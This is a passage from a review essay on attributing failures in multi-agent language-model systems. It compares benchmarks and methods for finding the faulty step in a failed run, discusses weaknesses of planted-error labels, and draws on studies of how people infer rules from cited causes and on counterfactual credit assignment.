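| TraceElephant: failure becomes inevitable | C | C | C |
| MP-Bench: every mistake | A, C | A, B, C | A, R, C |

A model that had learned to apply the Who&When guideline perfectly would score zero on these three runs under TraceElephant's rule.

### From 14% to about half

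In 2025, the best method Zhang and colleagues tested on Who&When named the labeled step in 14.2% of runs. According to *AgenTracer*, the accuracy of the leading reasoning models of that period was generally below 10%.

Part of the difficulty was counting steps. When Ma and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, it named a step number beyond the end of the log in 20.6% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 13.8% of runs by a hand-built team. Numbering the steps in the log raised accuracy from 15% to 40% on the automatic teams and from 6% to 21% on the hand-built one. Adding the annotators' guideline raised accuracy on the hand-built team to 24% but lowered it on the automatic teams to 35%, so it is not clear that the guideline helped.

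By late 2026, several methods no longer asked a model for an answer at all. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, pass a run through a language model and record its internal activity at each step. They then train a small network to rank the steps, using failures whose faulty step is already labeled. They compared this with GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from July 2026, which judged the run one step at a time:

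| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic teams | agents' own | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | agents' own | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, automatic teams | agents' own | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, hand-built team | agents' own | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | two thirds planted | 11% | 54% | 84% |
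| *Who&When Pro*, text runs | planted | 26% | 64% | 91% |

Stronger language models existed by the end of 2026, so the GPT-5.6 Luna column may understate what the best ones could do.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report slightly higher figures on Who&When, 47.6% and 34.5%, with a method that needs no step labels for training. It gives each step a score for how unusual the model's internal activity is, then adds part of the scores of the later steps that depend on it:

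final score = own score + γ × average score of dependent later steps

The number γ lies between 0 and 1, and the average gives more weight to later steps that rely heavily on the earlier one, as estimated from the model's attention. An early mistake can then rank above the more obvious problems it causes. The researchers chose γ and other settings using a small set of labeled runs.

On Who&When, the best methods of late 2026 name the labeled step about half the time for the automatic teams and a third of the time for the hand-built one. Small differences between methods mean little because there are few runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of them, including 29 by the hand-built team, so their score of 34.5% for that team means the method was correct on ten runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports beating the previous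 best by 3.45 points on the hand-built team, or two runs out of 58.

### What the judge can see

Incomplete logs limit accuracy. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its runs. TraceElephant records both outputs and inputs. With the full record and the correct answer to each task, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps named the faulty one 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to about 17%.

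Letting it replay parts of the run raised its accuracy to 33.3%. It proposed up to three faulty steps, changed the request at each to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This test is much weaker than the replays in section 8 because it doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded.

Errors were also harder to find when they came early. For the hand-built team, accuracy was 8% when the labeled step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often shows no sign of trouble until someone tries to carry it out.

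### Errors that researchers planted

The highest scores in the comparison by Jin and colleagues are on benchmarks with planted errors. *Who&When Pro* took successful runs, repeated each one exactly up to a chosen step, and made the agent go wrong there. The result was 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video, drawn from 26 other benchmarks. No annotator has to label the faulty step, and since the same agent had succeeded without the error, the procedure comes close to a but-for test.

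A planted error is only one possible cause of a failure. Suppose researchers made the refund agent read the outdated policy in runs that had originally succeeded. The refund would be wrong only when the agent also skipped the check, so the skipped check would be a but-for cause of every failure in the benchmark. But the label would always be step 2, where the agent read the policy. A model trained on these labels would learn to ignore the skipped check.

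Planting one error in a sound run also leaves out failures that already contained another mistake, as run 2 did, and failures that developed gradually. Both kinds of failure were common in the studies described in section 2.

Planted errors can also be recognizable from their wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step. It should not be able to detect, for example, that an agent is about to place a book that an earlier step reported missing. Yet it found the planted error in all 311 runs by one system in Who&When Pro, an agent that plays a text game, and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another. These two systems supply more than half of the benchmark's text runs, so ReCast's 91% is weak evidence that ReCast can trace an error through a run.

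The text-game agent's runs contained an even easier clue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent wrote down its reasoning up to the planted error but not afterwards. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 percentage points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, scored only 57–59% before the change but lost at most 9 points.

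On AFTraj-2K, which mixes planted errors with errors the agents made themselves, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each identified the right step in 50.3% of failures. The classifier did better on planted errors (66% to 48%), and GPT-4.1 did better on the agents' own (55% to 20%). Their overall scores matched only because about two thirds of the errors were planted. GPT-4.1 would have scored higher than the classifier if more of the errors had been the agents' own, as all errors in real logs are.

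ReCast can't have relied entirely on such clues. It was right on about 137 of the 163 failures in this benchmark. Even if it found all 108 planted errors, it must also have found at least 29 of the 55 natural ones, or 53%. But it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and it scored much lower on Who&When and TraceElephant, which it had not trained on.

### Weak models or an ill-posed target?

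The models may score low on natural failures because they are bad at the task, or because the task often has no single right answer. In and colleagues take the second view, arguing that earlier results reflect the design of the benchmarks and not a lack of ability.

Each model marked the faulty steps in every MP-Bench run three times, and the steps were ranked by how often the model marked them. This ranking was scored against the experts' ranking with a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on the hand-built team and 0.79 on automatic teams, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining three models from different families raised the score on the hand-built team to 0.50.

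This shows that models find many of the steps that experts object to, but not that they do so as well as an expert, because the researchers don't report how well one expert's marks would predict the others'. The researchers also note that a model's answers differ between runs, much as experts differ from one another. But a model's answers can vary by chance, whereas the experts gave reasons for their choices.

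Partial credit can also hide large differences between methods. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents were at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But blaming every agent identified exactly the right agents in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

The review by Ma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much doubtful labels matter. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 runs with clear labels and 7% of the 14 with doubtful ones. (One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this, apparently by mistake.) GPT-5's overall accuracy was about 31%. If it had done as well on the doubtful runs as on the clear ones, it would have scored 53% and made about a third fewer errors. That estimate may be too high, since runs with clear labels are probably easier. The reviewers had also compared the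 labels with the models' answers, which could have made them quicker to doubt a label when a model disagreed with it.

Even with better labels, GPT-5 would still be wrong on nearly half of the clear runs. Experts initially agreed on about 80% of Who&When labels, and probably on at least 64% of the steps in TraceElephant, far above the best scores on either benchmark. On the text-game runs, where the location of the planted error is not in dispute, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 all missed it more than 40% of the time. Doubtful labels and weak judgment both explain some of the errors, but in late 2026 weak judgment seems to account for more of them.

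A failed run can sometimes be repaired in several ways, so even a perfect judge could not always narrow the fault to one step. Ma and colleagues edited the coordinating agent's plans or instructions in failed runs and let the runs continue. After the edits, 18–28% of the runs succeeded on two sets of assistant tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. In some runs, several different edits each worked. Luck may explain some of these successes, as it did in other replay studies, but when repairs at several steps work, a benchmark that accepts only one step number would mark the others wrong.

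### Do models judge fault as people do?

A model can name the same step as an expert for a different reason. In and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the models' explanations with the experts', and most models scored between 7 and 8 out of 10. The models ranked in much the same order when other models did the scoring. But these scores are hard to interpret, because no person graded the explanations and a small model that was much worse at finding faulty steps still scored above 6.

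Some models also have a bias about whom to blame. When it could run code and tests, the best model in *Verifying the Verifiers* agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another (0.833, compared with 0.929). Weaker models too often blamed a defect in the task when the agent was at fault. The judge that Du and Chen tested erred in the opposite direction, naming a culprit in incidents where nobody had done anything wrong.

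Models also rely heavily on what the agent wrote about its own decisions. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the text-game runs, the accuracy of the three language models fell by 42 to 46 points, to 15% or less. In some of these runs the reasoning contained the error itself, so a large drop is understandable. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were responding to what the agent claimed rather than its wording. Models have much less evidence to use when an agent skips a check without mentioning it.

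None of these benchmarks varies the rules while keeping the events the same, as the experiments with people in section 6 did. A simple test would give a model two copies of run 1, one from a shop that requires the check and one from a shop that doesn't, and ask what caused the wrong refund. People would probably be more likely to name the skipped check in the first shop, and a model that did the same would share this human tendency. But if a developer asked the model which repair would prevent more failures, its answer should be the same for both shops.

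## What can a learner infer from a named fault?

Suppose a reviewer shows an agent the log of run 1 and says, "The skipped check was the problem." Taken literally, this means only that skipping the check (C) was a cause of the wrong refund. The agent could learn more if it knew how the reviewer chose that step. If she names whatever broke a rule, the agent can infer that the shop requires the check, but it learns nothing about the rule if she names whatever would be most useful to fix.

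### What people infer from a cited cause

People often draw such conclusions. Suppose a student has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and she says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most listeners will guess that she was less likely to pass anatomy than physiology. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) tested such guesses in two experiments in *Inference From Explanation*.

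In the first, 154 people watched an animation of either two billiard balls or two employees. The balls had to get past blockers, one of which let through 80% of balls and the other 20%. The employees entered an office with a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. For some participants the outcome needed both events, and for others either event was enough. Participants then learned that a man named Ben had seen a similar scene and cited one of the two events as the cause. They rated whether they thought it was the abnormal one (the unlikely ball or the forbidden employee), from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely"). The average rating was 84.6 when the outcome needed both events and 41.4 when either was enough.

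The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the problem. Participants knew which event was abnormal but not whether the outcome required both events. On a scale where 100 meant that it certainly did, their answers averaged 74.1 when Ben cited the abnormal event and 27.3 when he cited the normal one.

These guesses fit the way participants chose causes themselves. In the second experiment, 87% cited the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events, and 33% did when either was enough. A listener who starts at 50% and hears the abnormal event cited should therefore put the probability that both were needed at 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73, which is close to the observed average. For the normal event, Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275, which also matches the observed average but looks like a mistake. Bayes' rule gives 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so listeners were more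 cautious than they needed to be.

Participants seem to have asked themselves what they would have said in Ben's place. The 80 whose own choice changed with the causal structure moved their guesses by 59 points depending on which event Ben cited, while the 44 who always chose the abnormal event moved theirs by only 31. Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could infer as much if everyone's preferences were reversed. The inference only requires the speaker and listener to have the same habits, and an artificial learner may not have ours.

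A learner can also infer other things about a person from how much someone blames them. In an experiment in *Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025), 50 people read 15 short stories in which someone blamed one person more than another. In one, a group project fails, Andrew blames George more than Amanda, and readers have to say who didn't try very hard. In others, they had to say who knew more, who was more capable or who had acted on purpose. On average, people gave the predicted answer for 13.2 of the 15 stories. Similarly, someone who hears that the agent is "to blame" for skipping the check might infer that it knew about the rule, more strongly than if they heard that "the skipped check was the cause".

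### One remark about run 1

Suppose a learner thinks the shop is equally likely to require the check or not. The learner then hears the reviewer name C as the cause of the failure in run 1, where the agent also read an outdated policy (A). The necessity–sufficiency scores from section 6 assume that a rule lowers the imagined chance of skipping the check from 0.8 to 0.2. If the shop requires the check, C scores 0.92 and A scores 0.68. If it doesn't, C scores 0.66 and A scores 0.92.

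If the reviewer names each cause with a probability proportional to its score, she names C 57% of the time when the shop requires the check and 42% of the time when it doesn't. After hearing C, the learner's belief that the shop requires the check should be:

0.5 × 0.57 ÷ (0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.42) = 0.58

So the remark hardly changes the learner's belief. But if the reviewer always names the cause with the highest score, she names C only when the shop requires the check, and the learner's belief that it does should rise to 1.

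Between these extremes is a speaker who chooses in proportion to the square of each score. Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, assume such a speaker in their model of a listener, although they take the scores from the correlation model. The table compares these reviewers and one who always names the most effective repair, and adds run 2, in which the agent also opened the wrong order (B):

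| How the reviewer chooses | Belief after hearing C, run 1 | Belief after hearing C, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to the score | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| in proportion to the squared score | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| always the highest score | 1 | 0.50 |
| always the most effective repair | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In run 1, the more consistently a reviewer names the highest-scoring cause, the more a learner can infer about the rule from her remark. In run 2, C scores highest whether or not the shop requires the check, so a learner can infer nothing about the rule from a reviewer who always names the top cause.

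Real reviewers may be fairly consistent. In the first experiment by Kirfel and colleagues, 89% of participants cited the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events. If reviewers of run 1 were equally consistent, the learner's belief should rise to 0.89. That is probably too high, because the two slips in run 1 differ less than the plainly abnormal and plainly normal events in the experiment.

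A learner that overestimates the reviewer's consistency will be overconfident. Suppose it assumes that she always names the top cause, when she actually chooses causes in proportion to their scores. If the shop has no rule about checks, she will still name C 42% of the time, and each time the learner will become certain of a rule that doesn't exist.

The reviewer may also choose which fault to name with a particular listener in mind. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, measure how good an explanation is by how much it helps the listener act well. In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbor with a thatched roof asks why. The thatch and the drought were both necessary, and hearing about either would rule out equally many possibilities. But the neighbor is deciding whether to replace his roof, so he needs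 to hear about the thatch.

Likewise, a reviewer may name the outdated policy when she talks to the team that maintains the policy folder, and the skipped check when she talks to the agent's developers. If the developers later train an agent on her comments, the agent will be learning from remarks meant for other people. It could mistake advice about what to repair for information about the shop's rules.

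### What the reviewer leaves out

In run 2, the learner might take the named step to be the only mistake. It would then start running the check but keep reading outdated policies and opening wrong orders. In the refund model, this would lead to no wrong refunds because the check catches every error. But 58% of runs would still contain an error, and if the check failed on a quarter of those runs, 14.5% of all refunds would be wrong. The result would be worse if the reviewer followed the earliest-step rule and named A. An agent that corrected only that mistake would still pay a wrong refund on 24% of its runs.

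A learner can sometimes reasonably conclude that an unmentioned step didn't matter. In another example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason, but he wonders whether a forgotten birthday is too. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob was going to apologize for that anyway, so mentioning the birthday would have been more useful if it had mattered, and he can infer that it didn't.

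This reasoning doesn't work for run 2. In that run, the check is the most useful thing to name even though the other two errors happened, so the reviewer's silence about them shows only that she thought them less worth mentioning. Harding and colleagues also describe two roommates who both took someone's milk, when either theft alone would have used it up. Naming both is more useful to the owner, but a speaker may name just one if the longer answer takes too much effort. A reviewer can avoid the problem by adding a few words, such as "and there were two other mistakes".

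Navarre and colleagues tested how much hearing a well-chosen cause helps a learner. They asked 298 people to work out the hidden rule of a game. A player drew a ball from each of four urns, which had 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% chances of giving a colored ball. The player won with a colored ball from the 40% urn, or with colored balls from both the 90% and the 10% urns. Everyone saw the results of ten draws, then predicted the result of each of the 16 possible combinations. One group also heard the cause of each result that scored highest under both the necessity–sufficiency and correlation models. Another group heard a different cause that had also contributed.

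| What participants received | Average correct predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|
| results and highest-scoring causes | 12.76 |
| results only | 11.93 |
| results and other true causes | 11.01 |

So hearing a true but less important cause was worse than hearing no explanation, presumably because people took it to be the main cause. Many learners who heard the highest-scoring causes still came away with an incomplete rule. A popular answer in that group was that only the 40% urn mattered, which correctly predicts 14 of the 16 combinations but misses the other way to win. This answer was also popular among people who heard no explanations, so the explanations did not create the mistake, but they often failed to correct it.

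### Learning from the result alone

Without a reviewer's remark, a learner might penalize every step of a failed run equally, including the harmless greeting at step 1. Over many runs the penalties on the greeting tend to cancel out, because the agent uses the same greetings in successful runs. But this can take very many runs, and the learner can infer little from any single failure about which step was at fault.

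*Counterfactual credit assignment* is a set of methods in reinforcement learning that deal with this by comparing an action with the agent's usual alternatives:

credit = result after the action taken − average result of the agent's usual choices at that point

Researchers developed well-known versions of this for teams of agents. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, these methods replace one agent's action while holding other behavior fixed. If we apply the idea to the steps of run 2, counting a correct refund as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the credits depend on what happens to the later steps. The last two rows below are measures from section 8 with the sign reversed:

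| How the learner assigns credit | Greeting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blames only the named step | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| penalizes every step | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| compares with usual choices, other steps as recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| compares with usual choices, agent carries on | 0 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.20 |

Both comparisons assign no blame to the greeting, but they also assign none to the wrong order. If the other steps are left as recorded, the outdated policy gets no blame either, as happens when the learner believes that the named step was the only mistake. Such comparisons also miss a mistake that the agent always makes (section 8), but a reviewer could point it out in one sentence.

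Several groups applied these ideas to language agents in 2026. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores the state before a decision, makes a different feasible choice and lets the same agent finish. Two equally useful searches then get equal credit. Replaying every decision would double the work, so a trained predictor estimates the credit for each action, and randomly chosen replays correct the estimates. The method picks the alternative independently of the original action so that the standard of comparison doesn't change with the action being tested.

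*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the role of chance by using the same random numbers in the real run and the imagined one, much as Mahale's measure does. The method needs tools that always return the same result, or stored copies of their results.

Other methods use narrower comparisons:

- *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much of each tool's context to keep. It spreads part of the penalty for a bad session evenly over the active tools. A small network then predicts how much lower the cost would have been if the agent had kept a given tool's context in full.
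- *COUNTERMEM* (2026) proposes up to four small edits to a failed action, such as a changed condition in a database query, and runs each one through a test suite or a similar checker. It uses the results to build the agent's memory.
- A method in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* sets up situations that look identical to the agent but differ in hidden facts, then replays them with and without a request for information. This would suit the refund check, whose value depends on errors that the agent hasn't noticed.

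A method called C3 replaces an action with a fixed default. Zhang warns that changing the default changes what the credit measures, a problem the but-for test shares (section 2). Another method, HCAPO, reassesses each action once the outcome is known. Zhang objects that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate an action's contribution from luck.

### People teaching agents

None of these studies shows what happens when a person names a faulty step to an artificial agent. The credit methods learn from results and replays, not from a reviewer's remarks. Kirfel and colleagues had people interpret an explanation given by a fictional person, and Navarre and colleagues used formulas to select causes. We therefore don't know whether reviewers would choose the same causes for an agent as for a colleague. Their choices may also be hard to predict when the log is incomplete. Droop and colleagues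 found that when people had to infer some of what had happened, the explanations they preferred departed from predictions in important ways.

An experiment could use the refund example. Each reviewer would see run 1 or run 2, in a shop that either requires the check or doesn't, and tell an agent which one step was at fault. The researchers would then compare the agent's beliefs about the rule with the shop's actual rule, and count how often the agent still read outdated policies and opened wrong orders.
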